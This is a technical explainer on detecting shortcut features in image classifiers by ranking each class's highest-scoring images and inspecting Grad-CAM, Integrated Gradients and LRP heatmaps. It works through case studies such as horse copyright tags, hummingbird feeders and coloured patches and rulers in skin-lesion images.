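# Finding shortcut features by inspecting the most confident examples of each class, and the limits of heatmaps

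## Shortcuts, class scores and heatmaps

An image classifier, a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, can be right most of the time for reasons unrelated to what the class names. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues examined a classifier that recognised some horses by a photographer's copyright tag at the bottom of the picture. About a fifth of the horse images in its dataset carried such a tag. The classifier no longer reported a horse when they cut the tag out of a horse picture, and its answer changed from "car" to "horse" when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car.

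Held-out accuracy, the usual check, did not reveal the shortcut. The dataset was PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes of object. Developers train on one part of it and test on another. Both parts come from the same collection, so the tag marked horse pictures in both, and a classifier that relied on it also got those test pictures right. Its average precision on horses (a measure of how reliably it ranks pictures with a horse above pictures without one) was 80.45%, compared with 81.60% for a neural network whose answers hardly changed when the tag was removed. Those two figures don't show which system depended on the tag, and the tags had gone unnoticed for almost a decade.

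A common way to look for shortcut features is to take the few images that score highest for each class and draw a heatmap on each to show which regions drove the score. A person then looks for anything that should not matter, such as a tag or a coloured patch stuck to the skin next to a harmless mole.

### What makes a feature a shortcut

A shortcut is an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means. A core feature belongs to the object or condition that the class names, as a mane belongs to a horse. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, make nearly the same distinction. They define a core feature as one that is always part of the object's definition, and a spurious feature as one that tends to appear with the object but is not part of it, such as fingers in images of the class "band aid". Shortcuts are called "spurious features"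 and "Clever Hans features", among other names. The second name comes from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his trainer's reactions. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that researchers who use different names for the problem mostly cite only their own community.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, built a toy version of the horse problem. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by location. All three also work on new pictures of the same kind, so testing on such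 pictures can't show which rule the network uses. When the researchers tested it on pictures where location no longer matched the class, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing, which showed that it had learned location.

People use their knowledge of the task to judge that shape is the right rule and location the wrong one, since the training pictures don't contain that information. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 machine-learning papers to see how researchers justify calling a correlation spurious. Only 12 used a causal definition, which is the standard one in statistics. The most common reason, given in 126 papers, was that the correlation would fail on new data. In 104 papers, the reason was that it was irrelevant to the task, and in others that it was harmful or that a human would not use it.

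Bell and Wang give the example of a photograph from ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes. It shows a person posing with a freshwater fish they caught, and its label is the name of the fish, "tench". ImageNet has a class for scuba divers but none for anglers, so only the fish counts as relevant and the person is treated as background. If there were a class for anglers, the person would be a core feature. A shortcut can also be valid evidence within a particular dataset. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that identified which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the token did help to predict the disease. But a diagnosis shouldn't depend on the token, and the detector did badly on scans from hospitals outside its training data.

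Formal definitions of a shortcut also depend on the task. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) identify three competing definitions in use: a shortcut is a feature that works on familiar data but fails elsewhere, a feature whose link to the label is not causal, or a feature that small adversarial changes to the image can disrupt. Their own definition, for tasks with two classes, starts from the core feature, which takes the same value on two images exactly when the images share a label. To decide whether another feature is a shortcut relative to the core feature, they take pairs of images that agree on one of these features and differ on the other, and measure which feature the model's errors follow.

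They then prove that if a task has a core feature, any model that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has at least one shortcut relative to it. This definition of a shortcut is too broad for someone inspecting a model, because the model's own output, treated as a feature, would ordinarily qualify. The definition also takes the true label of every image as given, so it again relies on knowledge of the task.

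Features outside the object can also help a model recognise it. In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) argue against dismissing every regular pairing of object and background as spurious. CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text descriptions, labelled a tight crop of a car "plug" with 46% confidence, but labelled the whole picture "car" with 80%. Context misled it on a picture of an apple, which it identified correctly from the crop with 99% confidence but labelled "tennis ball" in the full picture with 89%. They also cite an experiment in which other researchers trained one classifier on ImageNet objects alone and another on the backgrounds alone. The background classifier correctly identified nearly 75% of the images that the object classifier got wrong. Humans use context too, though Geirhos and colleagues point out that people cope much better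 than models when it is missing.

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) distinguish shortcuts that only raise a class's score from those that trigger the class even when the object is absent, and call only the second kind harmful. Their standard example is the hummingbird feeder, which is visible in 15% of ImageNet's training images of hummingbirds and partly visible in a further 15%. If a feeder beside a hummingbird slightly raises the classifier's score for "hummingbird", the classifier is using the feeder roughly as a birdwatcher would. But when the researchers collected photographs of feeders without hummingbirds, four ImageNet models labelled them "hummingbird". Some of these photographs showed bees on the feeder, and "bee" is an ImageNet class, so in those cases the feeder had overridden the correct label.

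Test accuracy can easily miss this, because a test set drawn from the same source as the training set may contain almost no feeders without birds. Detecting it requires an intervention test, which adds, removes or isolates the suspected shortcut and measures how the prediction changes. Cutting out the horse tag and pasting it onto the car were tests of this kind.

### From internal features to confidence

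The difference between adding to a score and triggering a class is easiest to see in the arithmetic of a classifier's last step. A neural network turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers, its internal features, in the layer just before the output. The network that Neuhaus and colleagues used has 2,048 of them. Each class $k$ then gets a class score, also called a logit, which is a weighted sum of the internal features plus a constant:

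$$f_k(x) = \sum_j w_{kj}\,\phi_j(x) + b_k$$

Here $\phi_j(x)$ is the value of internal feature $j$ on this image, $w_{kj}$ is the learned weight of that feature for class $k$, and $b_k$ is the same for every image. Feature $j$ contributes $w_{kj}\,\phi_j(x)$ to the score. Singla and Feizi rank the internal features by their importance to a class by averaging this product over the images that a model assigns to that class.

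Suppose a hypothetical classifier has two internal features, one that is high when a picture contains a hummingbird's body and one that is high when it contains a feeder. The score for the class "hummingbird" is 2 times the first feature plus 1.5 times the second, minus 1. In a picture of a hummingbird at a feeder, both features are 2, so the score is 4 + 3 − 1 = 6. In a picture of the feeder alone, the first feature drops to 0, so the score is 0 + 3 − 1 = 2.

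Whether a score of 2 is enough depends on the other classes. The softmax function turns all the class scores into confidences, which are probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_m e^{f_m(x)}}$$

Suppose there are two other classes, "bee" and "fountain", and both score 0. The bird at the feeder then gets a confidence of 99.5% for "hummingbird", and the feeder alone still gets 79%. If a bee on the feeder raises the score for "bee" to 4, the confidence for "hummingbird" falls to 12%, even though its score is still 2 and the feeder still contributes 3 points to it. The feeder's contribution triggers the class when the feeder is alone, but only adds to the score when the bee is there. In the real models, the feeder contributed enough that some pictures of bees at feeders were still classified as "hummingbird".

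Confidence depends only on the differences between class scores, so scores of 12, 10 and 10 give the same 79% confidence as scores of 2, 0 and 0. The image with the highest class score may therefore not be the one with the highest confidence, and an auditor who picks the top examples by score may end up with different images from one who picks them by confidence.

### How three kinds of heatmap are computed

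The weighted sum divides a score among internal features, whereas a heatmap shows how much each region of the image contributed to the score, according to some attribution method. An attribution method is a procedure that gives each pixel or region a number. The three methods below all take a trained network, one image and a class that the user has chosen, and they leave the network unchanged. Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients both use gradients. A gradient here is the rate at which the score changes when one pixel, or one number inside the network, changes slightly.

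Grad-CAM, the method of Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, works on convolutional networks. These process an image as a stack of grids called feature maps, and each map records how strongly one visual pattern is present at each place. Grad-CAM uses the maps of the last convolutional layer, where the patterns are complex enough to be parts of objects and still have a location. It computes the gradient of the class score, before softmax, with respect to every cell of every map. It averages these gradients over each map, which gives one weight per map, and then adds the maps together using those weights:

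$$L_k = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_m \alpha_{km}\,A^m\Big)$$

$A^m$ is the $m$-th feature map and $\alpha_{km}$ is its averaged gradient for class $k$. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so the result shows only regions that count in favour of the class. Selvaraju and colleagues included this step because without it the maps sometimes highlighted more than the chosen class. The resulting map is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells in the older networks they used, and software enlarges it to overlay the picture. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" covers the cat and the map for "dog" covers the dog. In networks whose internal features are the averages of the last feature maps, the weights $\alpha_{km}$ equal the class score weights $w_{kj}$ up to a constant factor.

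Integrated Gradients gives a number to every pixel. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed it to repair a fault in the plain gradient, and they show the fault on a function of one variable, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. This rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a method that consults only the gradient at that point gives $x$ no credit for an output that $x$ alone produced. Their remedy is to start from a baseline image $x'$, usually a black one, and to move in a straight line from it to the real image $x$, collecting gradients along the way:

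$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

The method averages the gradient for pixel $i$ over all the blends between the black image and the real one, then multiplies the average by how much that pixel differs from black. In the one-variable example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half, so the average is one half. Multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the change in output. In general, the values for all the pixels add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the network's output on the image and on the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues define $F$ as an output between 0 and 1, such as a confidence, but the same calculation works on a class score. A computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations. A pixel's value can be positive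 or negative, and the pixels the method picks out need not lie on the object. On a picture of a cabbage butterfly, it also picked out the leaf.

Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, or LRP, needs no gradients. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, begin with the output score itself and call it the relevance of the output neuron. They then hand it back through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to what each of them put in:

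$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hj}}\,R_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ in the layer below and $w_{ij}$ is the weight on its connection to neuron $j$. For example, a neuron with relevance 3 that received inputs of 4 and −1 passes back relevances of 4 and −1. A neuron that feeds several others adds up the shares it gets from each. The total relevance stays the same all the way back to the pixels, so the pixel values add up to the score. Positive values are evidence for the class and negative ones are evidence against it.

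The formula fails when the inputs to a neuron sum to zero, and practitioners use several variants that avoid this. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints that more than one formula can satisfy, so two people can run LRP on the same image and network and get different heatmaps.

LRP also works on classifiers that are not neural networks. The horse classifier, for example, summarised small patches of the image in one long list of numbers and computed a weighted sum of them. When Lapuschkin and colleagues ran LRP on one of its horse pictures, most of the relevance fell on the lower left corner, where the tag was. After they edited the tag out, the relevance in that corner vanished and the rest of the heatmap stayed the same.

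## Why the highest-scoring images of a class often contain its shortcut

The heatmap that pointed to the copyright tag was for a horse picture that had one. About four in five horse pictures in that dataset had no tag, so their heatmaps could not have revealed it. Someone with time to inspect only a few pictures per class therefore has to choose them well, and the usual choice is the pictures the classifier scores highest.

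### The audit step by step

The audit has six steps:

1. Run the trained classifier on every image in a dataset and store the number it gives each class.
2. Sort the images from highest to lowest, separately for each class.
3. Keep the top *k* images of each list, with *k* small enough for a person to look at them all.
4. Draw a heatmap on each of these images, for the class whose list it is on.
5. Record everything the heatmap highlights outside the object, and count how many of the images share it.
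6. Run an intervention test on each suspected shortcut.

Skipping the second step can leave whole classes unexamined. *CNN-Based Retinal OCT Classification* (2026) studies a model that sorts retinal scans into three conditions and a normal class. The researchers drew Grad-CAM heatmaps on eight scans from the first ten batches of their test set. Because the test set was ordered by class, all eight showed the same condition. The researchers acknowledge that their heatmaps don't cover the other three classes.

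The sixth step measures how much a model depends on a suspected shortcut. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) demonstrates this with a planted shortcut, a white square of 5 by 5 pixels in the top left corner of every training picture of a car and no picture of a cat. The model trained on these pictures gets 98.0% right on a test set with the square and only 63.0% on one without it. A second model, trained without the square, gets 83.5% and 86.5% on the same two sets, so the square has little effect on a model that doesn't depend on it. A heatmap with a bright corner could have raised the suspicion, but measuring the effect, 35 percentage points, requires comparing the test results.

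### What to rank, and how many images to keep

The number stored in the first step can be the class score or the confidence. Confidence saturates. With a single rival class, a lead of 10 points in class score gives a confidence of 99.995%, and a shortcut that adds 2 more points raises it only to 99.9994%. The images stay in the right order if the computer keeps enough digits. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, the confidence rounds to exactly 1 when the lead is more than about 17 points, and images that tie at 1 are ordered arbitrarily.

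Confidence also depends on the other classes, because a feature can raise one class's score but raise another's more. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) measured how often this lowers accuracy on ImageNet. For each of 357 classes with a known shortcut, they compared the accuracy of 89 models on the ten validation images where the shortcut was strongest and the ten where it was weakest. In 15.7% of these classes, the models did worse on the images where the shortcut was strongest. An extreme case is "car wheel", whose shortcut, the metal body of a car, is a core feature of several other ImageNet classes. Accuracy on "car wheel" was 54.2 percentage points lower where the car body was prominent.

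Ranking by confidence would push such pictures down the "car wheel" list, because a car class gets most of the probability. Ranking by class score could leave them near the top. The class score is therefore better for finding everything that counts towards a class, and confidence is better for finding what makes the classifier choose that class over the others. Getting both takes almost no extra computation, because the classifier produces them in the same run.

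The rule for choosing a class's images also matters. If the list for "hummingbird" includes only images with that label, it leaves out photographs of feeders without a bird, which are the clearest evidence that feeders alone can trigger the class. A list of the images that the model assigns to "hummingbird" includes them, but the same rule would leave car wheels that the model mistook for cars off the list for "car wheel". Singla and Feizi used both rules. They chose images by the model's prediction when they asked people to judge whether an internal feature was core or spurious, and by the true label when they collected images to check that the feature's heatmaps highlighted the same visual attribute in all of them.

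Lists based on labels also pick up labeling mistakes. Wang and colleagues looked at the five classes whose accuracy dropped most when the shortcut was present. Among the validation images where the shortcut was strongest, 80% contained objects from more than one class, compared with 8% where it was weakest. A prominent car on the "car wheel" list may therefore indicate a doubtful label as well as a shortcut.

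In a larger dataset, the top images are selected from more candidates. ImageNet has roughly 25 times as many training images as validation images, and Wang and colleagues found that the shortcuts were easier to see in the top ten training images than in the top ten validation images. Each class has only 50 validation images, so the top 20 are two-fifths of the class and not very different from a random sample.

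A *k* of one is too small. *A Dataset-Centric Benchmark of Deep Learning Methods for Grape Leaf Disease Classification* (2026) shows a Grad-CAM heatmap for one leaf that the model identified as having downy mildew with 92.9% confidence, and notes that a single example can't establish that the model consistently relies on biologically meaningful evidence. Singla and Feizi showed their annotators five images at a time. A larger *k* gives a rare shortcut more chances to appear, but even 20 images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes requires 20,000 heatmaps.

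### A worked example

A class score is a weighted sum of internal features, so a shortcut with a positive weight raises the score of every image that contains it and ranks those images higher. Wang and colleagues report results consistent with this. The models' accuracy over all 357 classes was 10% to 30% lower on the images where the shortcut was weakest, although some classes showed the opposite pattern.

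The more a shortcut adds to an image's class score, the further it can move the image up the ranking. For example, a class might have 1,000 images, each with a core score, the part of its class score that comes from the object itself. The core scores follow a standard normal distribution, so they average 0 and about two-thirds lie between −1 and 1. A shortcut occurs in 100 of the images, regardless of their core scores, and adds 2 points to each one's class score.

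To find out how many of these 100 images reach the top 20, look for the cut-off $t$ that leaves 20 images above it:

$$900\,Q(t) + 100\,Q(t-2) = 20$$

Here $Q(z)$ is the fraction of a standard normal distribution that lies above $z$. The equation holds at a cut-off of about 2.90. An image without the shortcut needs a core score above 2.90 to reach the top 20, and fewer than 2 of the 900 have one. The shortcut lowers the required core score to 0.90, which about 18 of the 100 images with the shortcut exceed. The shortcut is therefore in about 18 of the top 20 images, compared with about 2 of a random 20.

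The same calculation for weaker and rarer shortcuts gives the following expected numbers:

| Images with the shortcut | Points it adds | Number in the top 20 | Number in a random 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 18 | 2 |
| 10% | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 5 | 2 |
| 1.5% | 2 | 6 | 0.3 |

Ranking helps most with the rare shortcut. Only 15 of the 1,000 images contain it, but about 6 of those are in the top 20, while a random 20 would include none of them about three times in four. *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* (Linhardt, Müller and Montavon, 2023) lists similarly low rates for some known shortcuts. Coloured patches occur in 1.5% of the training images of harmless moles in a skin-lesion dataset, and a grey frame occurs in 2.8% of ImageNet's training images of mountain bikes. Other shortcuts are much more common. A watermark or web address occurs in 43.8%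 of the images of the class "carton", so a random 20 would include about nine with this shortcut, and ranking is hardly needed to find it.

The shortcut that adds half a point is harder to detect. Five images out of 20 is more than the expected two, but a random 20 would contain five or more about 4% of the time. Across 1,000 classes, each with some harmless feature in a tenth of its images, that would produce about 40 false alarms. The count in step 5 therefore needs to be compared with the count in either a random set from the same class or the bottom of the list. Wang and colleagues use the bottom. When they rank otter pictures by the strength of the shortcut, the top pictures show water and the bottom ones show otters on land, which makes clear what feature the ranking reflects.

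A smaller *k* gives a higher proportion of shortcut images but fewer of them. The half-point shortcut is in about 30% of the top 5 images, 26% of the top 20 and 20% of the top 100. But 30% of five images is only one or two, too few for anyone to notice a pattern.

These numbers depend on simple assumptions, including that the shortcut and the core score are independent, which is probably often wrong. A photograph with a large feeder, for example, may show the bird small and half hidden. If the core score averages 1 point lower when the shortcut is present, a shortcut that adds 2 points has a net effect of only 1, and about 10 of the top 20 images contain it instead of 18.

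Even under the original assumptions, the 18 shortcut images at the top are unusual among shortcut images because their core scores average about 1.4, well above the class average of 0. They show the object clearly as well as the shortcut, so their heatmaps are likely to highlight both. Someone who expects a shortcut to replace the object in the heatmap could look at all 18 and conclude that the model is working properly.

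### How one shortcut hides another

A list of 20 has only 20 places, and the strongest shortcut takes most of them. In the table, a shortcut that adds 1 point and occurs in 10% of the images fills about 10 places when it is the only one. Suppose that another 10% of the images contain a second shortcut, which adds 2 points, and that no image contains both. The cut-off now has to satisfy

$$800\,Q(t) + 100\,Q(t-1) + 100\,Q(t-2) = 20$$

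and it rises from about 2.28 to about 2.98. The stronger shortcut is in about 16 of the top 20 images and the weaker one in about 2, which is no more than a random 20 would contain. The classifier relies on the weaker shortcut exactly as much as before, but the ranking no longer brings it to light.

If the two shortcuts occur independently, about ten images contain both, and those images have a lead of 3 points. The weaker shortcut then appears in about 6 of the top 20 images, but about 5 of those also contain the stronger one. Someone looking at the heatmaps has to notice two separate things in the same image, and may stop after finding the first.

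Inspecting more of the top-ranked images turns up some examples of the weaker shortcut. When no image contains both shortcuts, the weaker one appears in about 19 of the top 100, compared with 10 in a random 100. It takes less work to set aside every image with the shortcut already found and rank the rest again, which puts the weaker shortcut back in about 10 of the top 20. This only works if someone can identify all the images with the first shortcut, which is easy for a grey frame and harder for, say, a type of lighting.

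A legitimate feature can also keep a weaker shortcut out of the top-scoring images. If a tenth of the images are close-ups that show the object unusually well and therefore score 2 points higher, the top 20 would be mostly close-ups whose heatmaps highlight the object, even though the classifier also uses a shortcut that adds 1 point.

### Two early uses of ranking

Two studies from 2020 combined scores with heatmaps to look for shortcuts. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) used anomaly detectors, which learn what ordinary data look like and give everything else a high score. The network turns an image into a coarse grid of non-negative numbers, and the anomaly score is their sum, so the grid can serve as a heatmap without a separate attribution method.

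Liznerski and colleagues trained the network with ImageNet pictures as the ordinary data and horses from PASCAL VOC, the dataset with the copyright tags, as the anomalies. If the network had learned to recognise horses, the horses should have been the brightest part of the heatmaps. When they ordered horse pictures by score, they found high values on bars, grids and fences, because many of the pictures show horses jumping over bars or standing in fenced areas. They also found high values on the copyright tag, which they already knew about from earlier work, but they show these in a separate group of pictures chosen to illustrate the effect. The fences are better evidence that ranking pictures by score helps find shortcuts, since they appeared in the ordered pictures.

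The other study automated part of the inspection, because looking at every heatmap in a dataset takes too much work. In *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2020) proposed a rule that flags an image when three conditions hold. The model's output for the class must be above a threshold. The heatmap must miss the object, meaning that its brightest pixel falls outside the area annotators marked as the object. The heatmap must also be faithful, meaning that the pixels it highlights drive the output. To measure faithfulness, they started from a blurred copy of the image, restored its pixels in order from the brightest in the heatmap to the darkest, and recorded how fast the model's output rose.

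A heatmap can miss the object either because the model relied on something else or because the heatmap misrepresents what the model relied on, which is why the third condition is included. The brightest pixel of a Grad-CAM heatmap fell outside the object in about a quarter of the images, averaged over two datasets and two models.

The flagged images included correct predictions of "person" that relied on a horse or a motorbike, "tennis racket" that relied on the court, and "skis" that relied on the poles. The researchers then looked for the same features in the model's errors and found that it had labelled a riderless motorbike "person". An intervention test would create such a picture on purpose. They give examples but don't count how many flagged images involved a shortcut, so the study shows that the rule can work but not how often. The rule also requires the object to be marked in every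 image, and most classification datasets don't include these marks.

### When the top of the list misleads

Ranking relies on images with the shortcut still standing out by their scores. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, gives a reason to doubt this for images that the model trained on. An image's training loss measures how far the model's confidence in the correct label falls short of 1. Early in training, the loss is low on images that fit the shortcut and high on the exceptions. By the end, a large network has memorised each exception, and the loss is close to zero on both groups. Ranking training images by confidence would then reveal little about the shortcut. Kumar states this as a premise and reports no loss figures.

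The paper's experiment uses Waterbirds, a dataset for telling waterbirds from landbirds in which the background is the shortcut. In 95% of its 4,795 training images, the background matches the bird. Kumar reasoned that a memorised answer should change more easily than one that follows from a general rule, and blurred every training image to see whether the fully trained model's prediction changed. The prediction changed for about 70% of the exceptions (waterbirds on land and landbirds on water), compared with 7.3% of the landbirds on land and 3.5% of the waterbirds on water. The test flagged 462 images, of which 169 were real exceptions. Kumar then retrained the model with more weight on the flagged images, and its accuracy on the worst of the four groups rose from 57.3% to 80.8%. These results come from one dataset and one training run.

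The same paper contains evidence that ranking can still work on held-out images. Before the retraining, the model correctly classified 93.6% of the test images of waterbirds on water but only 57.3% of those on land, so the background still made a large difference on images it hadn't memorised. The objection also applies more to confidence than to class scores, because two images can both have a confidence close to 1 while one has a much higher class score. Kumar doesn't report class scores. It is safer to rank held-out images if there are enough of them, and otherwise to rank training images by class score.

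More generally, the top-ranked examples depend on the dataset as well as on the model. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) reports this for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, a language model. For one neuron, the top sentences from the question-and-answer website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. For the same neuron, the top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from a collection of novels were about people taking things out of a pocket or a briefcase. Anyone who had seen only one of these lists would have formed a clear but mistaken idea of what the neuron does.

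Two annotators then looked for a common pattern in sets of ten sentences, without knowing how each set was chosen. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets containing a neuron's top ten sentences, compared with 14% of the sets drawn at random. But they also found one in 82% of the sets containing the top ten sentences for a random direction, which is an arbitrary weighted combination of neurons that there is no reason to think is meaningful. Across four datasets, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

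Bolukbasi and colleagues' explanation has two main parts. BERT represents similar sentences by similar numbers, so the sentences furthest out in any direction tend to be neighbours and to resemble one another. Each dataset also covers its own region of possible sentences, so the sentences furthest out differ between datasets. They recommend checking any such pattern on several datasets.

This applies only partly to class scores. Unlike a random direction, the score for "horse" has been trained to separate horses from everything else, so whatever the top horse pictures share is more likely to affect the score. But image classifiers also tend to represent similar pictures with similar numbers. If the top ten horse pictures all come from one riding competition, they will share a fence, a sponsor's banner and the same afternoon light, and perhaps only the fence raises the score. A pattern in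 the top images is therefore a reason to test each shared feature by intervention, and a second dataset would show which of these features recur.

The top images can also make the model's other predictions look better than they are. *Robust Multicentre Detection and Classification of Colorectal Liver Metastases on CT* (2026) includes Grad-CAM heatmaps for a model that detects tumours that have spread to the liver. In two scans with a predicted probability of 0.8, the highlighted regions overlapped visible tumours. In a third scan, which had no such tumours but a predicted probability of 0.6, the heatmap spread across the abdomen and was brightest outside the liver. These few examples are only an illustration, but someone who looked only at the most confident predictions would have seen the first two scans and not the third.

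*Interpretable Prostate Cancer Detection using a Small Cohort of MRI Images* (Monfared, Gharib and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that closely follows the first five steps. The researchers drew Grad-CAM heatmaps on the eight cancer images with the highest predicted probability of cancer and the eight normal images with the lowest. In the cancer images, the heatmaps mostly highlighted the central prostate and pelvic region, which the researchers took as evidence that the model had learned clinically relevant features and not artefacts. They noticed weak highlights near the borders of a few normal images but didn't test whether these affected the predictions.

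Their test set had only 33 images, 21 with cancer and 12 without, so the "top eight" normal images were two-thirds of the normal ones, and the ranking left out only four. The heatmaps on the normal images were almost blank, which the researchers took to mean that there were no suspicious findings. But heatmaps for the cancer score could easily be almost blank whatever the model relied on to call an image normal, so the fourth step uses a heatmap for the class whose list the image is on.

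The model was right on 90.9% of the test images. On 142 images from another collection, its AUC (the probability that it ranks a random cancer image above a random normal one) was 0.494, no better than guessing. Monfared and colleagues point to differences in scanners, file formats and labelling between the two collections, any of which could have caused the failure, so the result doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut. But plausible heatmaps on its most confident images did not mean that the model would work on images from elsewhere.

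None of these studies measured how often the audit finds a shortcut when one exists. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) criticizes heatmap studies of shortcuts on similar grounds, because most examine images one at a time and include no statistical test across the dataset. The closest figures to a hit rate come from *SpurLens* (2025), which starts from a named cue and uses an object detector to rank images by how clearly the cue is present. People who checked the ten highest-ranked images per class agreed with the detector 89% of the time for 20 classes from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, and 84% of the time for 25 ImageNet classes. Agreement on the ten lowest-ranked images was about 95% for both datasets. These figures measure how reliably a ranking gathers examples of a cue someone has already named, but not how often a ranking by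 class score would reveal one nobody had thought of.

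## The coloured patches in skin-lesion images

Many studies of shortcuts in medical images use the example of coloured patches that appear on the skin beside harmless moles. The images come from the ISIC Archive, a public collection run by the International Skin Imaging Collaboration. Researchers have examined this shortcut with heatmaps, edited images and statistical tests, so these methods can be checked against one another.

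### Where the patches come from

In *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features*, Reimers, Penzel and colleagues trace the patches to the Study of Nevi in Children, or SONIC (a nevus is a mole). The study supplied more than 9,000 of the first 10,000 images in the ISIC Archive. The archive lists a collection of about that size, "Moles in children", which dates from February 2015 and contains 9,251 images, all benign. The images were labelled benign based on clinical assessment, repeat images that showed no change, or both.

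In *Clinical and dermoscopic stability and volatility of melanocytic nevi*, Scope, Dusza and colleagues report photographing the backs of 443 schoolchildren in Framingham, Massachusetts, at age 11, and 366 of them again at 14. On the first visit they took close-ups of up to four moles per child: the largest on the upper back, the largest on the lower back, and one picked at random from each area.

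*Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) calls the patches colour calibration charts, while *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2020) calls them band-aids. Either way, a patch shows that an image came from a particular study, which contributed only benign moles.

Nauta and colleagues downloaded 19,298 benign and 2,506 malignant images from the archive. Patches appeared in 8,973 of the benign images (46%) and in none of the malignant ones. The exact counts depend on the download, and *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) reports patches in 8,349 of 17,881 benign images and none of 2,513 malignant ones.

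The patches, at 46%, are about as common as the watermarks in ImageNet's "carton" class, so a random sample would show them without ranking. Ranking is more useful for the eight-class version of the data that Linhardt and colleagues used, where the rate in the affected class is only 1.5%.

Other artefacts in the archive vary just as widely in frequency. In *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026) found dark corners in 9,187 of the 25,331 images in the 2019 ISIC dataset (36%), rulers in 3,445 (14%) and surgical ink in 621 (2.5%). A random sample of 20 images would contain about seven with dark corners, but would have a 60% chance of containing none with ink.

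### Two opposite readings of a heatmap

Some early heatmaps linked coloured patches to the wrong diagnosis. In *PatchNet*, Radhakrishnan, Uhler and colleagues (2017) tested a classifier that judges small squares of an image separately and averages the results. For comparison, they drew Grad-CAM heatmaps for an ordinary network trained on images from the 2017 ISIC challenge. In two of the six sample images they show, both benign, Grad-CAM marked green and blue bandages as evidence that the lesion was malignant. They called this curious and took it as an example of the danger of networks that can base a decision on a single feature.

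Rieger and colleagues concluded the opposite, that their network used the patches as a sign of a benign lesion. They drew Grad-CAM heatmaps on test images that the network had classified correctly and saw that the patches were bright in the heatmaps. In both studies, the researchers interpreted the heatmaps themselves.

The two studies used different networks and different data, so both readings could be correct. But nothing obvious in the training labels would have led the earlier network to associate patches with cancer, since the archive's patched images are all benign. The network may have reacted to a block of strong colour that was rare in its training data.

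The heatmap may also have been misleading. A bright bandage means "benign" on a Grad-CAM heatmap for the benign class and "malignant" on one for the malignant class, and the two heatmaps can look the same. These heatmaps were also doubtful because Grad-CAM missed much of what experts considered typical of melanoma. On the images where experts had marked such structures, it recovered only 28.5% of the marked areas on average, compared with 68.8% for PatchNet.

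Painting out the two bandages would have shown whether they raised or lowered this network's predicted probability of cancer, but Radhakrishnan and colleagues report no such test. Their remark is therefore weak evidence about what the network had learned, though it is a good example of how a heatmap can show where a network responds without showing which answer that region makes more likely.

### The rulers

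Rieger and colleagues noticed a second shortcut in their heatmaps, which suggested that the network was using rulers in the images. Doctors often place a ruler beside a lesion they think is cancerous, to record its size. In what the researchers call a "very rough cursory count", 13% of the malignant images and 5% of the benign ones contained some kind of measure.

A ruler is much weaker evidence than a patch. Rieger and colleagues had 2,282 malignant and 19,372 benign images, so their percentages imply that about 300 malignant and 970 benign images contain a ruler. Most images with a ruler are therefore benign, but about 23% are malignant, compared with about 11% of all images. The difference is also hard to notice in a few pictures. In a comparison of 20 random malignant images with 20 random benign ones, the malignant set would contain no more rulers than the benign set about 27% of the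 time.

Rieger and colleagues also trained a second network with a penalty for giving importance to the patches. Its heatmaps no longer highlighted the patches but still highlighted the rulers. The penalty applied only to the regions the researchers had marked.

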